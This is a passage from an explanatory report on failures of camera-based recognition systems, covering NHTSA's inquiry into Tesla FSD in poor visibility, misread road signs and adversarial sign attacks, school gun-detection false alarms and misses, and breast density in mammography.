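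These systems depend on a driver who is ready to take over. NHTSA says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they imply that FSD can do more than it can. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In its 2019 manual, Tesla told owners not to use Autopilot in bad weather with poor visibility.

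### What the July 2026 request asks for

Nobody outside Tesla knows how far away FSD can detect a vehicle in fog. NHTSA asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed. An engineer could use these numbers to replace the 100 metres assumed in the example above and calculate a safe speed. NHTSA also asked for a list of conditions that the system cannot recognise as dangerous, and for the distance that Tesla owners drive with FSD each month, from which it could begin to estimate a crash rate.

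The request defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear. This excludes ordinary darkness and rain, which a car can deal with using its headlamps and wipers. The results would therefore provide little evidence about the unlit-road failures in the previous section.

A second group of NHTSA's questions concerns "direct photon-counting". In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that this breakthrough eliminates the degradation its cameras experience in glare. The company has not published a technical description. The name suggests that the network receives raw counts from the sensor, before an image signal processor turns them into a finished picture. This could preserve faint differences that the processing discards, and a network trained on such data might avoid the poor results that *Raw or Cooked?* reported for an ordinary detector. But raw data can't undo clipping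 or remove light that the lens scattered before it reached the sensor, so a claim that the technique reduces the degradation would be easier to believe. NHTSA asks for test results and for Tesla's assessment of whether the update would have helped in each crash. It also asks which cars and software versions have the update.

Tesla had also given the agency an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA says it appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system, and asks for the related messages, test records and safety assessments. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the document is not public. It might describe a few incidents or a systematic comparison, which would be very different kinds of evidence.

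### Cameras alone or with other sensors

Any self-driving system needs cameras, because signs, lane markings and brake lights are designed to be seen. The argument for using only cameras is that people drive by sight, and that each additional sensor adds cost and can produce data that conflicts with the camera images. Musk has argued that such conflicts make a car less safe.

How much an extra sensor helps depends on the rule for combining it with the camera. Suppose that in fog a camera misses 20% of stopped vehicles and a radar misses 10%, that each raises a false alarm on 1% of empty stretches of road, and that their errors are independent. The numbers are invented:

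| Rule for braking | Vehicles missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera alone | 20% | 1% |
| Both must detect the object | 28% | 0.01% |
| Either one is enough | 2% | about 2% |

Requiring the camera and radar to agree before braking makes false alarms very rare but misses more vehicles than the camera alone. The Tesla in Delray Beach required this agreement for emergency braking, so its radar could not make up for the camera's failure. Braking on either signal misses far fewer vehicles but doubles the false alarms, and sudden braking on an empty motorway is also dangerous. Radar can also help without this trade-off. If it repeatedly finds vehicles that the camera does not, the car can warn the driver that the camera's view is poor and slow down gently.

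The evidence for relying on cameras without radar is strongest in clear air. Both cars in the Florida crashes had radar. In the earlier IIHS tests, cars with radar were no better at identifying pedestrians than cars with only cameras. The 2025 Tesla Model 3 in the AAA tests, built after Tesla dropped radar, avoided the dummy in nine of its ten night runs. None of these tests took place in fog, smoke or low sun, so they don't cover the conditions that concern NHTSA.

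Radar is well suited to glare and fog. Sunlight does not blind it, and its waves, commonly about 4 millimetres long, are far longer than a fog droplet is wide, so they pass through fog with little scattering. Lidar, which scans the surroundings with laser pulses, captures shapes in more detail than radar and works in the dark because it supplies its own light. However, the wavelength of that light is usually shorter than a droplet's width, so fog scatters it much as it does visible light. Lidar therefore helps less than radar in fog and dust.

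Tesla reportedly knew of the problem. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 快科技, repeats an account by the American site Electrek in which Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras and Musk overruled them. According to the same account, Musk later conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar existed. This evidence is second-hand, and it concerns what people at Tesla believed, not what radar would have done in the nine crashes. A direct test would be to drive the same car towards a stationary target in fog and low sun, with the radar on and then off, and compare the detection distances. NHTSA's request could allow a similar comparison, since it covers every version of the system from 2020 to 2026, both before and after Tesla dropped radar.

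### The position in December 2026

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer and faced fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation if it did not. By early December there was no public sign of an answer, a recall over visibility or a decision to close the analysis. Tesla may have replied in private, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential. In September, CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* still described the investigation as it had stood in March, as did Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) in October. The two million recalls in that title date from 2023. They concerned drivers' misuse of Autopilot and followed an investigation into crashes with parked emergency vehicles.

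Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of owners on 21 November 2026. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla promises in the release notes better speed control in bad weather and a new vision network that improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. The Turkish newspaper article *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* points out that Tesla has not explained how it calculated that figure. An average over all driving could improve greatly even if the system performed no better in fog, because most people do only a small share of their driving in fog.

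Improvements may not reach every car under investigation. Musk told shareholders in December that the older Hardware 3 computer has about one-eighth the effective memory bandwidth of its successor, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). NHTSA has asked which hardware can run the photon-counting update.

Version 15 also changes how the car monitors its driver. The cabin camera can now check attention in more cases when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses, which should help. But Tesla has made the monitoring less strict in the driving profiles meant for higher speeds, where the car travels farther during each second the driver takes to react.

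## Road signs and lights misread by vehicle cameras

In July 2021, a Tesla driving along a highway kept displaying an amber traffic light that wasn't there. Its software had mistaken the moon, which was low in the sky and unusually yellow, for the light. The moon was clearly visible, so the error was in how the software interpreted the image. Vehicle camera systems have also misread billboards, flags and restaurant signs, and researchers have deliberately caused similar errors by altering road signs.

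### Mistakes on ordinary roads

The evidence for the moon case comes from the car's owner. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light*, he wrote that the car "wanted to keep slowing down". He later added that it had not slowed drastically but had moved hesitantly, according to Automology's *Tesla’s Autopilot Thought the Moon was a Yellow Traffic Light*. A second owner posted a similar video. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists social media posts and press articles as its sources.

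The moon and a traffic light can appear the same size in a single frame. Both the moon and a 30-centimetre lamp 34 metres away are about half a degree wide. If the car drives 17 metres towards the lamp, the lamp appears twice as wide, while the moon stays the same size. At 108 km/h this takes about 0.6 seconds, so software that compared frames could tell them apart.

In June 2021, another Tesla owner filmed his car's display as it showed a stream of traffic lights flying out of the lorry ahead. The lorry was carrying real traffic lights, all switched off. The car was travelling at about 80 mph and never seemed to brake, according to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* Tesla's manual page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes a feature that uses cameras and GPS data to slow the car for every light it detects, even an unlit one. The car may not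 have braked because the GPS data showed no junction nearby, or because the owner had not switched the feature on.

The billboard case is better documented because the owner, Andy Weedman, could repeat it. His Model 3 kept braking next to a billboard that showed a police officer and a stop sign and reminded drivers to stop for school buses. Weedman published a photograph and a video, which appear in Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*. The detector correctly recognised the pictured stop sign, but the system responded as if the sign were real. Jalopnik points out that a car trained to ignore signs on billboards might also ignore a real stop sign standing in front of one.

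Accounts of what a car did can also conflict. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020) reports that a Tesla slowed and stopped for a restaurant's sign. Levin, in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, writes that in the owner's video the car began to slow on a 40 mph road and then continued. Levin's account is more reliable, since the OECD labels its summary as AI-generated. Schrader (2020), in *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*, describes another case in which a Tesla mistook round red lettering on a waving flag for a stop light.

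A car can also recognise a real sign and still respond wrongly. The Drive's *Teslas Can Be Tricked Into Stopping Too Early by Bigger Stop Signs* describes owners' cars stopping at varying distances from the junction. This could happen if the software estimates distance from the size of the sign in the picture. If it uses a width of 75 centimetres for every stop sign, it will place a 90-centimetre sign 30 metres away at only 25 metres.

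These clips can't show how often such errors happen, because owners rarely post videos of a car reading a sign correctly. All of them involve Teslas, but that may be partly because a Tesla displays what it detects, which makes its mistakes easy to film. None of these incidents caused a reported injury. Levin argues that it is safer for a car to recognise too many stop signs than too few, though he warns that slowing unexpectedly at highway speed is dangerous. NHTSA investigated complaints that driver-assistance systems braked suddenly with nothing ahead. Misread signs could cause this, but so could many other errors. The agency closed the case partly because of a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that this did not rule out a defect.

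### Stickers, shadows and projected images

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an object or image that makes a recognition model fail. On road signs, a hiding attack keeps the model from detecting a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that isn't there. The best-known early example is RP2, a method from 2018 that used stickers on stop signs. Its developers reported it worked 63.5% of the time on the model they designed it for. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign recognition.

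A small pattern can outweigh a sign's shape because a network adds up evidence, and a feature can strongly affect the total even if it covers little of the picture. Suppose a detector gives 2 points for an eight-sided outline, 2 for a red surface and 1 for white letters, and reports a stop sign at 3 points or more. An ordinary stop sign scores 5. A small sticker with features that the model associates strongly with other objects might subtract 3 points, leaving 2. The detector would then miss the sign even though its outline is intact. Real networks also add up evidence, but the features they learn are much harder to name.

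Training doesn't prevent these misreadings because the training pictures contain few of the patterns that cause them, so the program's response to those patterns gets little correction. People see a stop sign with a sticker on it, but texture bias may make the program more likely to misread the sign, since the sticker changes its surface but not its outline.

A shadow can add a pattern to a sign without anyone touching it. If the sunlit part of a sign receives 50,000 lux and the shaded part receives 10,000, the shadow's edge has a contrast of −0.8. A network's filters respond to that edge as they would to a painted one. Shadows of branches are common in training pictures, but shadows with unusual shapes may be rare.

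Projected or displayed images can fool a vehicle's camera without a real sign. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that used projections to expose weaknesses in driver-assistance cameras. In a demonstration by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), a stop sign appeared for a split second in an advert on a digital billboard, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often. Radar could help a car reject a projected pedestrian, because a flat image on the road doesn't return a person's echo, but radar can't read signs.

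### Tests on production cars

Most of these experiments used models from academic research, which may differ greatly from the software in a car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published hiding attacks on four production cars from 2023 and 2024. They chose the cars from the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but do not say which ones they tested.

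The researchers had no access to the cars' software. They designed the stickers to fool two academic detectors and then tested whether the same stickers also fooled the cars. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, and an attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when it should have. Each attack had ten combinations of academic detector, car and type of sign:

| Attack | Reported success on the model it was designed for | Reported success on other models | Combinations that fooled a production car |
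| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 (2018) | 63.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 60.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 98.8% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked. Both hid a stop sign from the same car, and both succeeded in all three runs. FTE's developers had reported success against an unnamed production car, but the attack failed against all four cars tested here.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may be a major reason. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed the spot.

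This makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. A fake sign has to work only once. If an attack has a chance p of working at each of n moments, and the moments are independent, then:

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five such moments, the chances are:

| Chance at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Faking a sign |
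| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | over 99.9% |

Successive frames look alike, so the moments are not independent and the true gap is probably smaller. Wang and colleagues estimated the gap from measurements on academic detectors, using common driving speeds. With memory included, SIB's success at hiding a stop sign from detectors it was not designed for fell from 38.9% to 12.4%, while its success at faking one was 64.2%. They did not test fake signs on the four cars, but a car that keeps every detected sign in memory could be especially vulnerable to a sign that appears only briefly, like the one on the digital billboard.

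Memory can't explain all the results. One car showed no sign of remembering a stop sign after 20 seconds, the shortest interval tested, and none of the attacks fooled it. The only car the stickers fooled had the long memory. Differences in training are another likely reason the attacks failed, because a sticker designed for one network may have little effect on another that learned from different pictures.

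The slow speed of the tests also favoured the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to reach the sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, which gave the cars far more chances to detect it. Three runs per combination are also too few to show that a sticker never works. One that worked 30% of the time would still fail all three runs in about a third of tests. All the runs took place in bright afternoon light.

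Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by the five brands on the list, but the researchers tested only one model from each of four of those brands. Different models from the same brand may use different cameras and software.

Maps could provide another check. An accurate map would show a stop sign even if stickers hid the real one, and a car could use it to flag a traffic light detected in the middle of a motorway as a possible error. But maps go out of date and may omit temporary signs at roadworks. Tesla's use of GPS data also didn't prevent Weedman's car from stopping at the billboard.

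### Flashing emergency lights

The flashing lights on police cars and ambulances warn drivers from far away, but they can make the vehicle harder for a detector to recognise. Feldman and colleagues used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to record a white Honda Civic with red and blue emergency lights on its roof, then ran the video through four widely used detectors. While the lights were off, the detectors' confidence that the picture contained a car stayed above 0.9. Once the lights were flashing, the scores of three detectors repeatedly fell below 0.4, and in one frame a detector's score was 0.03.

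In a recording of a blue light, the confidence scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rhythm that a light sensor measured from the lamp. The lamp causes lens flare, which changes the colours and brightness of the car in the picture. A vehicle travelling at 108 km/h covers about 23 metres between dips in confidence. Good frames between the flashes might be enough for a system that needs only one detection, but a system that waits for several in a row could respond late. Adding object-tracking software, which should bridge short gaps, did not solve the problem.

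The effect depended on the lamp and the surrounding light. With the red and blue lights, one detector scored the car below 0.4 in 20% of frames, but with a blue light it still scored the car above 0.9 in 90% of frames. In a separate test with a phone camera five metres from a car, the same detector's lowest score was 0.95 in strong daylight and 0.59 in darkness. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would still detect the car at 0.59.

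Feldman and colleagues then tried two remedies, a program that removes flare from the picture and retraining on night scenes with artificial emergency lights added. They tested them on real videos of emergency vehicles. The table gives the average confidence:

| Detector | Original | Flare removed | Retrained | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

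Retraining alone accounted for nearly all of Faster R-CNN's improvement. This suggests that the flare had left enough of the vehicle visible to detect, and that the original detector had been trained on too few pictures like these. But the researchers measured only confidence, and a detector that gives higher scores to real cars may also raise more false alarms.

### Crashes into parked emergency vehicles

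The research followed a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021. That month, it wrote to Tesla asking how the cars detect flashing lights, road flares and reflective vests, and how they respond in low light, according to Transport Topics' *US Asks Tesla How Autopilot Responds to Emergency Vehicles*.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reviews 16 crashes involving emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, drivers could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the Tesla section's example, a driver at 108 km/h needed only 4.5 seconds to react and stop. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, although the cars had detected their hands on the wheel.

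The collision warning sounded just before impact in most of the 16 crashes, and automatic emergency braking activated in about half. In those cases the car detected something, but too late. Flashing lights could cause such a delay, but so could software that ignores radar echoes from fixed objects.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 reported crashes. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) includes the emergency-vehicle crashes in a group of 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. The group also includes collisions with a turning lorry and a child leaving a school bus, so late reactions were not only to vehicles with emergency lights.

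NHTSA's main finding in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) was that Tesla's weak system for keeping drivers engaged was not appropriate for how much Autopilot allowed the car to do. Tesla's December 2023 recall was meant to improve the warnings to drivers. When NHTSA closed the case, later crashes and its own tests of updated cars led it to open another to examine whether the recall had worked.

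Nobody has shown that flashing lights caused these crashes. Feldman and colleagues used a Tesla camera but not Tesla's detector, and they had no access to the crash recordings. After receiving their findings, NHTSA said it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately when flashing emergency lights were present. This statement supports a connection but does not identify the cause of any particular crash. Tesla replied that its programme for reporting security flaws did not cover deliberate changes to a car's surroundings, but this reply does not address ordinary emergency lights.

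Tesla could test whether flashing emergency lights explain the crashes by running the crash videos through the software each car was using and checking whether the detection scores changed with the flashes. It would also need to drive the same cars towards a parked vehicle at night, with its emergency lights on and then off. If the cars responded equally late both times, the flashing would be an unlikely explanation.

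## School cameras that reported a bag of chips and a clarinet as guns

Gun-detection software runs a recognition model on footage from a school's existing security cameras and sends an alert when something in the picture resembles a firearm. Unlike a camera in a car, which gets a closer view of a sign as the car approaches, a school's camera is fixed and often far from the people it films. In 2025, American schools had both false alarms, which can bring armed police to a child, and misses, which can leave a gunman unreported.

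### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student named Taki Allen was with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The school's detection system, made by a Virginia company called Omnilert, reported a possible gun. Omnilert's own monitoring staff looked at the image, thought it showed a gun and forwarded it to the school district, according to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

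| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

Officers surrounded the students with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and searched him. They found the bag.

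The district's reviewers corrected the detector's mistake within two minutes, but police still responded. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner quotes the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds.

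Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them from the police department. The district said staff outside its safety office get these messages only for awareness. A district spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators should contact central security staff directly. The district could not produce attendance logs for the training it said it had given.

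The inspector general also attributed the original alert to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, rather than to the bag alone. He was holding an "unidentified item" that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it. In Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* (2025), Allen remembers having "two hands and one finger out". All three accounts mention his hands, and because training pictures of guns often show a hand around the weapon, a detector could learn the grip as a shortcut.

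Lighting may have contributed too, since the alert came about 40 minutes after sunset. Omnilert has not released the image, citing its privacy policy. The district could test the explanations by using the same camera to film a volunteer at noon and after dark, first holding the bag in different ways and then empty-handed.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and does not take race into account. But a detector that receives no information about race can still make more errors on people with darker skin, for instance because their hands contrast differently with the objects they hold. Investigators would have to compare false-alarm rates between groups of students to find out.

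### What the students allege

Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and several others on 17 November 2026. No court has ruled on their claims. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, the plaintiffs allege in their complaint that the three officials who cancelled the alert recognised a bag of chips, and that the principal later opened the original alert and sent a screenshot to the school's police officer.

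The main disagreement is over what the principal knew. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation of the alert, whereas the inspector general says she had not noticed it. If she overlooked it, a clearer display might have prevented the police response, but it would not stop someone who had read the cancellation and called the police anyway.

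According to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the suit also alleges that the officers had the picture but did not look at it properly before drawing their guns, and that they had not seen the cancellation.

The students also allege that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. If so, the rating was a poor guide to the chance of a real gun, because hardly any of the county's alerts turned out to need the police. The students want damages and an order stopping the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. Omnilert has apologised for what they went through and says it will respond in court.

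### The clarinet and the people who checked it

In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a system made by ZeroEyes reported a student's clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes has analysts check each detection before notifying a school or the police. Jacobs writes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this human check "apparently failed".

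The principal asked parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". This suggests the student was holding the clarinet like a rifle, though she did not say so directly. If he was, the detector and the analysts were both responding to a real resemblance.

People can make this kind of mistake too, because a distant object may occupy only a few pixels. Suppose that a camera records 1,920 pixels across a view 90 degrees wide. At a distance of 30 metres, the picture covers a width of 60 metres, or 32 pixels per metre. A pistol 20 centimetres long is then about six pixels long, and so is a chip bag of the same size. A clarinet 66 centimetres long and 3 centimetres thick becomes a line of 21 pixels by one, with no visible keys. The image no longer contains the details that distinguish the clarinet from a gun barrel, so neither a person nor a better model could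 find them.

Someone who sees a music room or a group of teenagers sharing snacks still has good reason to doubt that the object is a gun. A video clip helps more than a single frame, because people handle a clarinet and a rifle differently. The Kenwood principal had a video but paused it to enlarge one image, which gave her less information.

Reviewers also see an unusual selection of pictures. ZeroEyes told Undark, for the article *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, that its analysts' screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. The analysts therefore see only the few frames, out of millions, that the detector rates as most likely to show a gun. They will probably make more mistakes on these than on ordinary footage.

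Omnilert's staff approved the alert at Kenwood, but the district's staff cancelled it. Omnilert's spokesman said the object still looked like a gun to most people. After police showed Allen the image, he said it looked like a bag of chips. Neither man is neutral, but Omnilert could test its spokesman's claim by mixing the image with pictures of real guns at the same distance and showing them to people who had never heard of the case. Their answers would show whether most people make the same mistake as the detector.

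### A gun outside the cameras' view

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. Omnilert's system was running at the school but did not report his pistol.

The company told Undark that he had not shown the weapon "within the field of view of cameras running visual gun detection". If that is right, the detector never received a picture of the gun. This was a failure of coverage and not of recognition, so better lighting or more training would have made no difference. The distinction is easier to see as a product:

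chance of detection = chance that a gun is in view × chance that the detector recognises a gun in view

If the cameras get a usable view of the gun in 40% of shootings and the detector recognises the gun in 95% of those cases, the system detects the gun in 38% of shootings. A perfect detector would raise this only to 40%, while getting a usable view in 80% of shootings would raise it to 76%. More cameras still wouldn't show a gun inside a bag, which is why some critics would prefer metal detectors.

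Omnilert's wording does not rule out that a camera without the detection software had the pistol in view. The company says there were cameras at the location, and it has since advised schools to turn on gun detection on every suitable camera. The district also said that the weapon was not visible, but both the district and the company had an interest in showing that the software had not failed.

A wounded student, Antonyous Henin, has sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. According to Futurism, the suit alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known about its system's limits, and cites marketing that promised "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired". Blaming the failure on camera coverage does not rebut this complaint, because a school that relied on such a promise could reasonably have expected the company to explain where the cameras needed to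 be.

### False alarms when guns are rare

If a school has 100 cameras, each supplying one frame a second for ten hours a day, its detector processes 100 × 36,000 = 3.6 million frames a day. If the detector wrongly reports a gun in only one frame in ten million, it will raise an average of 0.36 false alarms a day, or about 65 in a 180-day school year.

Real guns are much rarer. Suppose that one comes into view at this school once a year and that the detector has a 95% chance of recognising it:

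share of alerts that are real = 0.95 / (0.95 + 65) = 1.4%

If a gun comes into view only once in ten years, the share of alerts that show a real gun falls to about 0.15%, even though the detector classifies almost every frame correctly. Raising its threshold would reduce false alarms but cause it to miss more guns.

These numbers are illustrative. Real systems may examine more frames or require a detection in several frames before sending an alert. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so one chip bag can cause dozens of false detections that the software combines into a single alert.

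In Baltimore County, the inspector general found that the system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required staff to contact the police. The rest may not all have been errors, though WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* describes them as false positives. An alert about a police officer's pistol, for example, would be correct but need no response.

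The students' lawyer says there are 12 false alarms a day in the county. The district reports more than 7,000 cameras, though the inspector general counted 9,500. With 7,000 cameras and the hours assumed above, the software would judge 252 million frames a day, so 12 false alarms would mean one false alarm per 21 million frames. Even if the lawyer's figure is right, the detector could have a very low error rate per frame.

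### Published figures and independent tests

A school deciding whether to buy such a system needs to know how many false alarms to expect from each camera and what share of visible guns the detector finds. The companies' public claims help little with either. ZeroEyes trains its model on pictures of more than 100 types of firearm and says it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. That total doesn't show how accurate the system is without the number of false alarms and missed guns, and Jacobs writes that the company has released little data on accuracy or false alarms.

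Techdirt's *Student Gets Handcuffed, Searched At Gunpoint* (2025) quotes a passage in which Omnilert advertises carefully chosen training pictures and promises better accuracy, but gives no figure. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports the company's claim that its software "distinguishes guns from inert objects such as cell phones, hand tools". The software could do this most of the time and still raise thousands of false alarms.

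There is little independent evidence of how well gun-detection systems perform. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the limits of visual gun detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well scientifically but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. Undark also found little or no evidence that such systems have prevented a school shooting.

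School districts have disclosed little about how well these systems work. The district that includes Lawton Chiles pays $250,000 for its ZeroEyes subscription and would not say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat. In Baltimore County, residents and lawmakers called for a review of the system after the Kenwood incident, while the superintendent defended its use, according to GovTech's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Baltimore County Public Schools and the police reviewed their response to the incident, but the district's October update gives no accuracy figures for the system.

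A two-year state study of ways to detect weapons in schools may eventually provide more information. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) covers the first half of the study. But the published reports will leave out details about individual schools, which will make it hard to connect a system's results with its cameras and lighting.

In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission barred Evolv, which makes walk-through weapon scanners rather than camera systems, from making unsupported claims about its products. A student in Utica, New York, had carried a hunting knife through Evolv's scanners in 2022 and later stabbed a classmate.

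### The case for human review

Omnilert's defence is that its software should send anything that might be a gun to trained people, because missing a real one is the worst possible outcome. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. In the example with 65 false alarms and one visible gun a year, suppose that a reviewer also wrongly cancels 5% of the alerts about real guns:

| Who decides | False alarms that reach police each year | Real guns reported each year |
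| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector alone | 65 | 0.95 |
| Reviewer who cancels 95% of false alarms | about 3 | 0.90 |
| Reviewer who cancels 99% of false alarms | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Review removes most false alarms but causes a few guns to be missed. In Baltimore County, it seems to have removed nearly all the false alarms. However, police also searched Parkville High School in November 2025 after another Omnilert warning and found no threat, according to CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

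Omnilert points out that the district's staff cancelled the Kenwood alert within about two minutes, and says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". But the district's procedure did not guarantee that. Everyone who receives an alert can call the police, so each extra recipient adds another chance of error. If 15 people receive each of 2,000 false alarms a year, and each person overlooks a cancellation and calls the police once in 10,000 alerts, the police will get about three mistaken calls a year. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive the alerts and have them all use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

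After the incident, the superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to send an alert for people to check. By that standard, no number of false alarms would count as a fault in the software. Parents have more reason to care about how often the whole process sends police to an unarmed student, which depends on the detector, the reviewers and the rules for passing on alerts.

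The district could send alerts to its safety office first, and to principals and police only after someone there has confirmed a gun. This would probably have prevented the search at Kenwood. But the review, which took up to two minutes at Kenwood, would also delay the warning about a real gun, and the gunman at Antioch fired all his shots in 17 seconds.

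## Mammograms and dense tissue

In breast screening, as in gun detection in schools, the targets are rare. Radiologists in Norway's national programme find cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 examinations (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*). But the images are much better than a school's video. A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and a technician positions the patient and presses the breast flat, so exposure and pose vary little. The main obstacle is the breast tissue, which can hide a tumour even in a perfectly exposed image.

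### Why tumours disappear in dense tissue

Fat lets most X-rays through and looks dark on a mammogram. Glandular and connective tissue absorbs more of them and looks white, and so does a tumour. The share of X-rays that gets through a layer of tissue is:

share transmitted = e^(−absorption × thickness)

Rounded absorption values are 0.45 per centimetre for fat, 0.80 for glandular tissue and 0.85 for a tumour. A tumour 1 centimetre thick that replaces fat lets through e^(−0.40), or 67%, of the X-rays that the fat would have let through, a contrast of −0.33. If it replaces glandular tissue, it lets through e^(−0.05), or 95%, of what that tissue would have, and the contrast is only −0.05, about the same as that of the white lorry against the sky in the first section.

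A mammogram also flattens the breast into one picture, so strands of normal tissue at different depths can hide a tumour or combine into a shape that resembles one. Tomosynthesis reduces this overlap by taking several X-rays from different angles, which a computer combines into images of thin slices.

Radiologists sort breasts into four density categories, which come from BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system:

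| Category | Appearance on the mammogram |
| --- | --- |
| A | Almost entirely fatty |
| B | Scattered areas of dense tissue |
| C | Heterogeneously dense: enough dense tissue to hide small tumours |
| D | Extremely dense: mammography is noticeably less sensitive |

"Dense breasts" means categories C and D, but the boundaries between categories are blurry. Marthe Larsen and colleagues used commercial software to measure density in 200,000 Norwegian examinations, and it put a woman's left and right breasts in different categories 18.5% of the time.

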